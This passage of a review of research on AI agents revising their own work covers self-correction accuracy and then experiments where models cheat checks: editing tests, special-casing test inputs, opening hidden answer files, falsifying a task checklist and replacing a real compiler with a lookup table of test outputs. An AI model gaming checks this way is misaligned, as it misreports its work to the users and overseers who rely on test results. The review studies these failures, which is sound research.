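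This is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 2023. Huang and colleagues suspected that telling the model to look for problems had led it to choose wrong options that looked relevant. Rahmani and colleagues used simpler prompts that reminded the model of its earlier answers and encouraged it to refine them. The wording of the request may therefore matter as much as the format, which supports Reitich's view that fix and break rates depend on the operation and its inputs, not on the model alone.

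Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which tested 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine added 5.3 points on school maths, 6.7 on a harder maths set and 22 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA gain is suspiciously large because the models scored only 18.6% before revision, and guessing would yield 25% if the questions had their usual four options. Some of the gain may come from a poor first prompt, a flaw that Huang and colleagues found in earlier work.

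Comparing Reflexion with and without outside tools is more informative. Without them, Reflexion, which has a model write down lessons from its failures, lost 10 to 19 points on five of six datasets. With tools such as a search engine, it gained 2 to 8 points on all six. Tie and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, gained little from any added method. They attribute this to the checking it already does before it answers. If that is right, experiments on reasoning models understate the value of revision, because the models have already done some before giving their first answer.

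### Models that read their own mistakes

An agent's prompt contains its earlier attempts, including the bad ones. Language models learn to continue a text in the style of what came before, so a history full of errors might make the next error more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect self-conditioning and tests it with a very simple task. The model had a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

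All but the smallest models did a single step almost perfectly. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If a model had a constant 99% chance of getting each step right, half of its runs would reach 69 steps without a mistake. The error rate was rising as the task went on. The scoring by turn accepted any turn in which the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over mistakes do not explain the rise.

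The longer prompt alone could have caused the rise in errors. To separate its effect from that of the model's earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones and chose what share of them would be wrong. With the number of turns held fixed, accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so size had largely solved the difficulty with long prompts. Self-conditioning remained, since errors in the history still lowered these models' accuracy.

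Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not show self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the prompt, so the model works out each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. In models without thinking, removing earlier turns from the prompt also reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their answers did not eliminate it.

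Most of today's agents run on thinking models, so self-conditioning is less of a worry than it was in early 2025. But the experiment may understate how much it affects thinking models in real work. A model keeping a running total can ignore nearly everything it did before, while a coding agent needs its history to know which repairs have already failed. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including one in which the agent shops on a website.

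In a follow-up study, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) examined how a single error persists. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a 400-step bookkeeping task that required it to number each record. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's own past lines to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number without correcting it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

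The model was probably adding one to the last number it had written, so the error persisted but did not cause others. An exact external record corrected it at once, but Serval supplied that record at every step and did not establish whether a single reminder would be enough. Adding a block of irrelevant prose before each step made the numbering go wrong in all 20 runs. Adding a list of codes the model had already seen did the same, although the list reduced errors in another part of the task. Developers who add long logs to an agent's prompt could cause similar errors.

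### Feedback from a solver

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, used a loop much closer to a coding agent's. Answer set programming (ASP) is a language for stating the rules of a problem, and a program called a solver finds the solutions that obey them. The model translated a puzzle into ASP, the solver ran the program, and the model used the output to either accept the solution or rewrite the program. Across 1,000 problems and five models, average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them, after an average of 2.2 revisions.

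The gains varied widely across models. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 36.6% to 82.3%. DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five models without built-in reasoning, rose from 31.5% to 45.0% and needed more than five revisions on average. No comparison group retried without seeing the solver's output, so an unknown part of the gain comes from the extra attempts alone. In *GhostAPI-V*, a plain retry accounted for most of the gain.

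The errors that remained show what the solver's messages could and couldn't repair. Ishay and Lee classified the failures of the four reasoning models on logic grids and Sudoku variants:

| Final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Exceeds the time limit | 17 | 9 |
| Has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Runs but gives a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

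A solver always detects a syntax error and can locate it, but it cannot check whether a valid program describes the user's puzzle. Revision therefore almost eliminated syntax errors, while slightly increasing the number of programs that ran but were wrong. Ishay and Lee suggest that syntax errors had previously hidden the flaws in these programs, so revision may not have introduced them. In one group of reasoning problems, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.5% without revisions and 93.8% with them.

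The loop had outside feedback on whether the program ran, but the solver could not confirm that a solution was right, so the model had to judge its own work and decide when to stop. Of the solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 12% for o4-mini and 37% for DeepSeek V3. Across all five models, 634 of 4,534 accepted solutions (14%) were wrong.

### Perfect feedback and models that get stuck

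In the simple model of revision, a sound check lets accuracy climb towards 100%. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction under nearly ideal conditions in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They asked 19 models to write short texts that met exact requirements, such as containing a set number of words and certain phrases. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text violated, including how many words to add or delete. The loop stopped when a draft met all the requirements or after eight revisions.

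Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The best recent models come very close to the ideal, but many others do not. Model size predicted success poorly, since Llama 3.1 8B, at 75.8%, did better than Llama 3.1 70B and far better than Qwen3 32B.

Better first drafts did not explain the differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised drafts that Qwen had written, Llama met the length requirement in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Some models failed to act on the feedback. One version of Qwen3 typically left the length unchanged whether it was told to cut 10 words or add 20.

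Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of requirement, returned to an earlier draft word for word, and about half or more ended with the same draft three times in a row. Among runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, those that had repeated a draft were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how far the draft was from its target. This is a more direct sign of a falling fix rate than a flattening accuracy curve is.

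Jiang and colleagues tested whether clearing old drafts from the context helps a model that has begun to repeat itself. They continued each repeating run twice, once with the full history and once with only the current draft and its feedback. On the length task, removing the history raised the chance that Llama 3.1 8B would produce a new draft at the next step by 42 percentage points, but final success rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, new drafts rose by 49 points and success by five, to 8.3%. For some other combinations of model and task, clearing the history made repetition worse. Trimming the context changes what a model does next, but on this evidence it does little to help a model that can't carry out the correction.

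### How fast debugging gains fade

Repeated attempts to repair code follow a similar pattern. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) had 18 mostly older models debug their own solutions to HumanEval's short Python problems and fitted a curve to what each further attempt added. They model effectiveness after t attempts as E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the share of problems the model solves on its first try and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts, which is about half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one and a half for Qwen2.5-Coder. They conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

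Other debugging systems show the same pattern. Adnan and Kuhn cite one called LDB, which ran for up to 20 attempts on the same benchmark. The last 15 attempts together added only 2.4%.

GPT-4 solved 90.2% of HumanEval's 164 problems on the first attempt and 97.0% after debugging, which means it repaired 11 of the 16 it had initially failed. Codestral 22B, a weaker model, repaired 50 of 68. Later attempts add little partly because the few problems that remain are the hardest, so "losing debugging capability" is too strong a description of this pattern. There is still little reason to expect much from a tenth attempt if the first five have failed.

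Adnan and Kuhn propose a fresh start once the gains from revision have faded, in which the model sees only the original problem and writes a new solution. The resets in Jiang and colleagues' experiment kept the current draft. A fresh start avoids getting stuck on a bad approach, but it also discards whatever the model had learned from its failures. Because it is a form of resampling, the ceiling on resampling applies to it if the tests accept wrong programs.

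### Damage that the loop does not check for

The experiments described so far treat an answer as either right or wrong, but a revision to software can improve one property and damage another. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that security flaws accumulated over ten rounds of AI revision, faster in later rounds than in early ones. Some revisions made the code safer, but new and subtler flaws had often cancelled the improvement by the end.

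Asking for better security did not prevent this. Models often fixed the obvious flaws and introduced others in the same revision. The code became more complex over the rounds, and more complex code tended to have more flaws. The code also looked more sophisticated after each round, so a developer judging it by appearance might have trusted it more even as it became less secure.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar result from 96 sequences of revisions by GPT-4o. Even with explicit instructions to harden the code, security deteriorated at a rate of 28.6%. The paper attributes this to the model pursuing several aims at once, including new features, speed and readable code, and gradually drifting away from any aim stated only in the prompt. For example, its revisions removed input validation or broke the interface that other programs relied on.

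If functional tests were the only check, many of these revisions would count as harmless or even as improvements. The break rate that a study reports is therefore a minimum, because it covers only what the study measured. Repairs also become rarer as a loop goes on, while in the ten-round study the damage came faster. Stopping a loop as soon as its tests pass limits this kind of harm, because further changes to working code risk causing more of it.

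### What fix and break rates leave out

Outside feedback seems to protect right answers more reliably than it repairs wrong ones. When told only "right" or "wrong", every model kept nearly all of its right answers, but some did worse than chance at replacing the wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues' loop could not damage a finished text, yet most of the smaller models still failed more than half the time. An agent with a good check is therefore unlikely to ruin finished work that the check covers. How much unfinished work it can fix depends on the model, and the newest models tested did far better than the rest.

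These experiments don't show how often the same agents would exploit a weak check, because they gave the agents little opportunity to do so. In the question-answering studies, the model never saw the answer key and had no scoring code to manipulate. In Jiang and colleagues' study, meeting the listed requirements was the whole task, so no text could pass the check but fail the task. Ishay and Lee's models accepted wrong solutions, but nothing rewarded them for doing so, and misjudgement is the simplest explanation.

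This makes it risky to apply the measured fix rates to an agent that can read its tests. If a study scored programs with those same tests, it would count code that special-cases them as a repair. Lenient tests can also inflate the rates by passing programs that contain ordinary mistakes. Adnan and Kuhn note that various models' scores on HumanEval fell by about 20–30% when other researchers added stricter tests.

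A higher fix rate doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded because it could read a precise report of its errors and revise its draft until none remained. That skill produces almost perfect self-correction when the check matches the task, but if the check misses something the task requires, the same skill could lead the agent to a draft that passes without meeting the requirement. Measuring how often that happens requires an experiment whose check has such a gap.

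## Experiments on repeated attempts and cheating

Around 2024, researchers began to build experiments with checks that models could exploit. Early experiments had models rewrite tweets and essays to raise a score, and later ones gave coding agents tests that no correct program could pass. Repeated attempts usually increased cheating, in some experiments by a few percentage points and in others until agents cheated in nearly every run. Much of this variation depends on whether the agent could succeed without cheating and on what it remembered of earlier attempts.

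### The first studies of feedback loops

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, describe a model tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter. The model retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They call this in-context reward hacking, because the model's weights stay fixed and the behaviour comes from what accumulates in its prompt. It can arise when the model uses feedback to rewrite a text (output refinement) or to change how it acts (policy refinement). Tests on fixed datasets miss both, because they contain no feedback from earlier outputs. The tweet loop achieves its stated objective but causes harm that the objective doesn't measure, much as code revised over several rounds can pass functional tests while accumulating security flaws.

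In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave advice and scores from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote the essay. Three human annotators graded each version with the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

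The shared conversation seems to have caused most of the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. It widened with a longer history when both saw the same rounds. Pan, He and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. If so, the loop made the check itself worse, rather than helping the author find a loophole in a fixed check. A judge that never sees the history may avoid the problem. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its essays were rising in the later rounds.

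In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) compared independent attempts with repeated attempts in a loop. In their main task, a model could earn the reward only by editing a checklist to make the user believe it had finished research tasks that it had not done. In the loop, after each failure, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again with the whole history in its prompt. GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 independent attempts, but did so in 2% of its runs of the loop. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the cheating rate from just above zero to as much as 97%.

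More tries alone cannot easily explain the result for GPT-4o mini. With no exploit in 10,000 tries, the chance per try is very probably below 0.03%. At that rate, a run would need about 67 independent tries to have a 2% chance of at least one exploit, but the runs whose length is reported had only five or ten. Reflecting on failures must have made the exploit more likely as the run went on.

This set-up could not show whether reflection helps honest work, because honest work was not rewarded. Many of the successful transcripts lacked a coherent plan to deceive. In some, the model was trying to complete the research tasks, although it had been told in the prompt that it was too late. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to edit its own reward function, the most serious exploit in the set.

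### Coding tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* uses tasks closer to ordinary programming. It takes 349 SWE-bench bugs and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and alters their tests in two ways. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 when a counting function should return 2. In the conflicting version, the tests expect two different results from the same call. A program that follows the specification must fail in both versions, so any pass involves cheating.

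Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if a test contradicted the specification. They could still read and edit the test files, and they could submit up to ten times, learning after each failure which tests had failed. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special cases for the tested inputs. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

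The researchers compared agents that could submit several times with agents that could submit only once. Averaged over all the models, multiple submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

Subtracting one gain from the other doesn't show whether the loop did more harm than good, because the 3-point gain comes from tasks that an honest agent can solve and the 5-point gain from tasks that it cannot. The balance in real work depends on p, the share of tasks with broken tests. For every 100 tasks, the extra submissions would add 3(1 − p) honest passes and 5p cheats, so the added cheats would outnumber the added honest passes only if p were above 37.5%. If 10% of tasks had broken tests, the loop would add 2.7 honest passes and 0.5 cheats.

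This calculation probably overstates the loop's benefit, because it counts every pass on the original tasks as legitimate. Judge models flagged some of those passes as cheating, and when the researchers read a sample of the flagged attempts, they found that most did cheat. Part of the 3-point gain may therefore also come from cheating.

The SWE-bench agents also had a command line and knew the test command, so they could test their code many times before submitting. Even an agent with one submission was therefore already working in a loop. The comparison measures only the additional effect of sending an agent back after a failed submission, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of the whole loop.

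### Prompts, test access and a way to stop

Some other changes to the set-up affected cheating much more than the number of submissions did. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time with the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain any faulty test and not to fit the code to it, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original problems. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised cheating from 54% to 66% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.1.

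This sensitivity suggests that some of these passes reflect confusion about what the user wants. The loosest prompt asked for a function that met the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible, and a model might reasonably treat the tests as the better guide. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several turns, found that newer models also changed their code to suit incorrect test results, even though they could not alter the tests. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

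Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still write code that handled the test inputs as special cases.

The researchers also let agents end a run immediately by requesting human help if they found an error in the task. This option reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

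Under the original instructions, agents were already supposed to stop when they found a faulty test, but the loop kept reporting failures and prompting for another attempt. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore happened because the loop gave them no way to stop. This agrees with the mixed-task model, in which letting the agent give up removes most exploits on unsolvable tasks. The result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that a way to stop helps only if the model uses it. All eight models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to today's agents.

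### Games with a planted shortcut

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested agents on tasks they could complete without cheating. Its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, contains text games such as Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The agent can also browse files where the researchers planted a shortcut, such as the answer or source code that reveals a bug in the game. A program records a cheat when the agent opens the answer file or uses the bug.

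Across three games, 17% of runs contained at least one cheat, averaged over 12 models and four kinds of shortcut. A model's rate for one kind of shortcut poorly predicted its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited a bug in 28% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a hidden answer in 1.8% of runs and exploited a bug in 36%.

A separate experiment tested how difficulty affected cheating by five models in three games. The researchers reduced the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace them if they lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less.

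To study memory, the researchers had GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play runs of ten Wordle games, with the earlier games still in the prompt. The models often played several games before they first cheated, but once a model had cheated, it cheated again almost every time. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this set-up. The sample was small, with 20 runs for each model.

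Those two models may have lacked the opportunity to cheat more than the willingness. In a further test, they cheated in every run when the prompt told them where to find the answer file, and in none when they had to look for it. The other three models also cheated less when the file was harder to find. This could explain why cheating recurs, since finding a shortcut takes exploring, but a model that remembers where it is can use it again with almost no effort. In one transcript, Gemini recalled the file it had decrypted in the previous game and considered whether the same approach would work again. The exploit rate in such a run would be low until the model finds the shortcut and close to 100% afterwards.

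Opening a file is weaker evidence of cheating than passing an impossible test. The standard prompt allowed the agent to use the files and did not forbid reading any of them, so a first look may be curiosity. Repeated use is harder to excuse, and in some transcripts, models acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

Remembering a particular shortcut does not explain every case of repeated cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on a problem with access to a record of earlier submissions. Some saw an accepted cheat in the record, while others began with an empty record. All of them then received a new problem with an empty record, so they could not copy the earlier cheat from it. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others.

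Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, with rates of 39% and 32%. The habit was carried over mostly by the full conversation, not the notes. This is a reason to start a new conversation between tasks for long-running agents, in addition to giving them a chance to escape a failed approach.

### Exploits that pass between agents

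Agents that work in teams read each other's code and plans, so an exploit can outlast the agent that first used it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested this with two small open-weight models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained the models on synthetic documents about flaws in a testing program, then used reinforcement learning to reward any code that passed its tests. Both models learned to write code that made the program report success whether or not the answer was correct. The researchers counted a submission as an exploit only if it used one of three known methods, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

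The researchers then gave 14 other models up to ten passing solutions from one of these agents as examples. The examples came from different problems, and each was labeled as having passed the automated tests. With ten examples from the more influential agent, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. The rate was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. When the examples came from agents that had received only one of the two training stages, no model's average rate exceeded about 2%.

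Test feedback led some models that had rarely used the exploit to use it more often. In another version of the experiment, a model whose first submission failed received the test log and could revise its code for up to eight rounds. With ten examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an exploit at least once in 19% of these cases, compared with 3.8% without feedback, and GPT-5.5 did so in 25%, compared with 0.4%.

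Extra tries alone can produce much of such an increase. Eight independent tries at 3.8% would give a 27% chance of at least one exploit, more than Sonnet's actual rate. For GPT-5.5, eight tries at 0.4% would give only a 3% chance, so failure or feedback probably made an exploit more likely on each try. The comparison is rough because the feedback group contained only problems that the model had failed at first, and the GPT-5.5 figure varied considerably between repetitions.

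Hu and colleagues also removed the original agent and passed solutions along a chain, with each new agent seeing k passing solutions from the one before. Their analysis explains when an exploit will spread. Suppose a small share x of the solutions in circulation are exploits. An agent then has a chance of about kx of seeing one. Let θ be the chance that it produces an exploit after seeing exactly one, and u the chance that it passes without having seen any. If agents never invent the exploit themselves, its share among the next agent's passing solutions is approximately

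(kθ/u)x

An initially rare exploit spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if the ratio is below 1. Agents that solve more problems honestly have a higher u, so their correct solutions dilute the exploits. Honest success and exploits compete in the same way when a single agent retries.

The experiments broadly followed this rule. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems it found hard, the estimated factor was 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) when comments in the code justified the exploit, and below 1 without such comments. Justifications became more common and more persuasive along these chains, and the exploit spread. When the researchers mixed in enough correct solutions to make up about half or more of the candidates, the exploit declined.

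Correct work had a similar effect when one agent combined candidate solutions from four others. The final solution was an exploit in up to 43% of cases, depending on the model, when no honest candidate had passed the tests, but almost never when one had.

These results show how an exploit can spread once a team has it, but not how often one would appear. The researchers deliberately produced the first cheating agents and studied only three exploits of one testing program.

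### Iteration or difficulty

Cheating late in a run does not prove that iteration causes cheating, because the later attempts may be mostly on tasks the agent cannot solve, as in the mixed-task model. To separate the effects of iteration and difficulty, an experiment has to change the difficulty without lengthening the run, or add attempts without changing the tasks.

In the Wordle experiment, models cheated more in the harder games even though those games allowed fewer guesses, so difficulty can increase cheating without any extra attempts at the task. Having fewer guesses made honest success less likely but left the answer file just as easy to open. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks. Every task in that benchmark was impossible to complete honestly, but the original difficulty still affected how much of the code an agent had to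 understand, which may matter even for an exploit. Both results would make sense if agents respond to how hard the exploit is compared with the honest route.

*ImpossibleBench* also comes close to the second kind of experiment because all its altered tasks are impossible. No run can end early with a legitimate solution and distort the comparison, so the rise from 33% to 38% is an effect of allowing more submissions. The rise is surprisingly small, since ten submissions would have produced cheating in 98% of runs if each had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating. Most agents that were going to cheat on a task did so with a single submission, and most of the rest did not cheat even after repeated failures. Cheating rates must therefore differ greatly between models and tasks, so the formula for independent tries greatly overestimates cheating here.

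Hu and colleagues had one agent write a plan and a second write the code, either in a single attempt or in a loop of up to 16 attempts with test feedback. In one version of the loop the plan stayed fixed, and in the other the planner revised it after each failure. The table gives the share of problems on which the coder used a known exploit at least once.

| Planner and coder | One attempt | Loop with a fixed plan | Loop with revised plans |
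|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting planner, Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Exploiting planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Exploiting planner, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Exploiting planner, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary planner, highest rate for any coder | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

With an ordinary planner, the loop almost never led to one of these exploits, although the problems were hard and the tests were easy to fool. With an exploiting planner, repetition made the exploit more common for every coder in the table. Repeated attempts seem to have made an existing idea more common much more than they generated it. The result with the ordinary planner is less reassuring about simpler forms of cheating, because the count excluded programs that only special-cased the tests. *Honesty to Subterfuge* also shows that a model can discover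 an exploit by itself if it has to reflect on repeated failure and honest work is never rewarded.

Failure may affect cheating more than difficulty or the number of attempts does. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity for a task going badly. When the researchers weakened that pattern, the cheating rate fell from 97% to 39%. Weakening a pattern for tasks that were hard but progressing reduced the rate only to 77%, close to the 83% for an unrelated nostalgia pattern. The signal for a task going badly also tended to rise more before the first cheat than at comparable points in honest runs.

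If this holds for other models, a long run that makes steady progress should carry less risk than a short one that keeps failing. A loop that repeatedly reports the same failure would be the most dangerous, especially if the agent has no way to stop. But the two coding benchmarks allowed at most 10 and 16 submissions, so they did not test whether the pattern holds in optimisation runs of tens or hundreds of steps.

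## Long optimisation runs and wider search

In a long optimisation run, a search program repeatedly prompts an agent for new versions of the same work, scores each one and chooses which to develop next. Some runs last a hundred steps and others last days. A wider search generates several candidates at a time. Two studies found more false successes as the search went on. In two others, wider search or repeated redesign of the agent improved real results, while exploits stayed rare or became less common. The studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures, because they count different things and choose candidates differently.

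### Building whole programs against visible tests

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure the hidden-test gap on large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The hidden tests combine these features as a real user would, but add no requirements beyond the specification. The reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

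Zhao and colleagues compared three search methods in which a coding agent writes the program and an outer search program decides which version the agent should work on next. *Linear* search revises the latest version each time and returns the last one. *Autoresearch* also follows a single chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score. *AIDE* grows a tree of versions, and at each step it picks the most promising one and has the agent draft, debug or improve a program. The coding agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool that the researchers paired with several other models. A search usually took two to four hours.

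Most combinations of agent and search method came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three search methods. With Codex, Autoresearch produced the largest gap and AIDE produced the best hidden score, but with OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method matters less than the model.

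The gap grew with the length of the reference program. Its 90th percentile rose by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in length. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests. The benchmark's design probably adds to the effect. The longest group of tasks has about nine times as much code as the shortest group but almost the same number of visible tests (54 and 53 on average), so each test has to cover far more code.

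The researchers tracked the gap at every step to find out whether more search closes it. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, never reached zero. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps increased late in the search. The typical gap rose under AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap stayed high throughout and often grew.

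These curves are good evidence that longer search does not close the gap. They can't establish that longer search makes programs worse, because the gap can widen while the hidden score also rises.

### A real compiler replaced by a lookup table

In one run, the hidden score certainly fell. Codex, searching with AIDE, was asked to write a C compiler and produced a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

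The search had already found the better program, so the loss came entirely from the rule for choosing between programs. Even a few hidden tests would have been enough to pick the better one. The simple models predict this result when an exploit can reach a score that honest work cannot. That was apparently the case for a C compiler within a few hours of search, but honest work can reach such a score with much more effort. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, passed 97.8% of the same visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

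### How much of the gap is cheating

Zhao and colleagues sorted the SpecBench programs by kind of failure and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Most failures were features that did not work together or edge cases that the agent had missed. One database whose commands did not work together passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers describe this as a natural result of working through single-feature tests rather than deliberate cheating.

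Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had smaller gaps. If the gap came mainly from exploits, one might expect more capable models to have larger gaps, since a better optimiser should find more exploits. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models did generally cheat more. The gap therefore seems more likely to reflect how well a model can design a large program than how many exploits it finds.

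Claude's C Compiler also has a 14.5-point gap, although nobody had optimised it against SpecBench's tests. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it accepted many invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. Its developers had tested it on a well-known collection of more than 900 valid programs, which could not reveal that defect. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too. A simpler reading is that some of the gap on this task comes from what the visible tests leave out, and would exist without any search against them.

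This weakens the view that agent loops mostly search for exploits, because the agents had hours to maximise a score and still seldom took a route like the lookup table. Part of the view still holds, since it doesn't depend on what the agent intends. If a database of disconnected pieces passes every visible test, a search guided by those tests gets no signal to replace it. Telling the agent not to cheat would do little here, because it isn't cheating.

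Improving the visible tests instead had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues kept the hidden tests unchanged and added visible tests that combined features, starting with simpler tests and then adding some about as hard as the hidden ones. The added tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

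The researchers conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the feedback, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to build. For the compiler, they suggest that the larger set of tests placed conflicting requirements on closely connected code. If the agent was struggling to pass those tests, its visible score is unlikely to have risen, so its hidden score must have dropped by about 25 points or more with the larger set.

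### Tuning code for a hundred steps

The same four researchers had earlier studied shorter pieces of code in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper that Zhao and colleagues reprint with SpecBench. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps improving code against a visible score. Most of the tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a single operation on a graphics processor. For these, the visible score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel installed.

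A run counted as reward hacking if the kernel was faster on its own but training with it was no faster, or failed. The share of tasks with such a false gain rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper suggests that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, and that later search increasingly favours changes that improve only the visible score.

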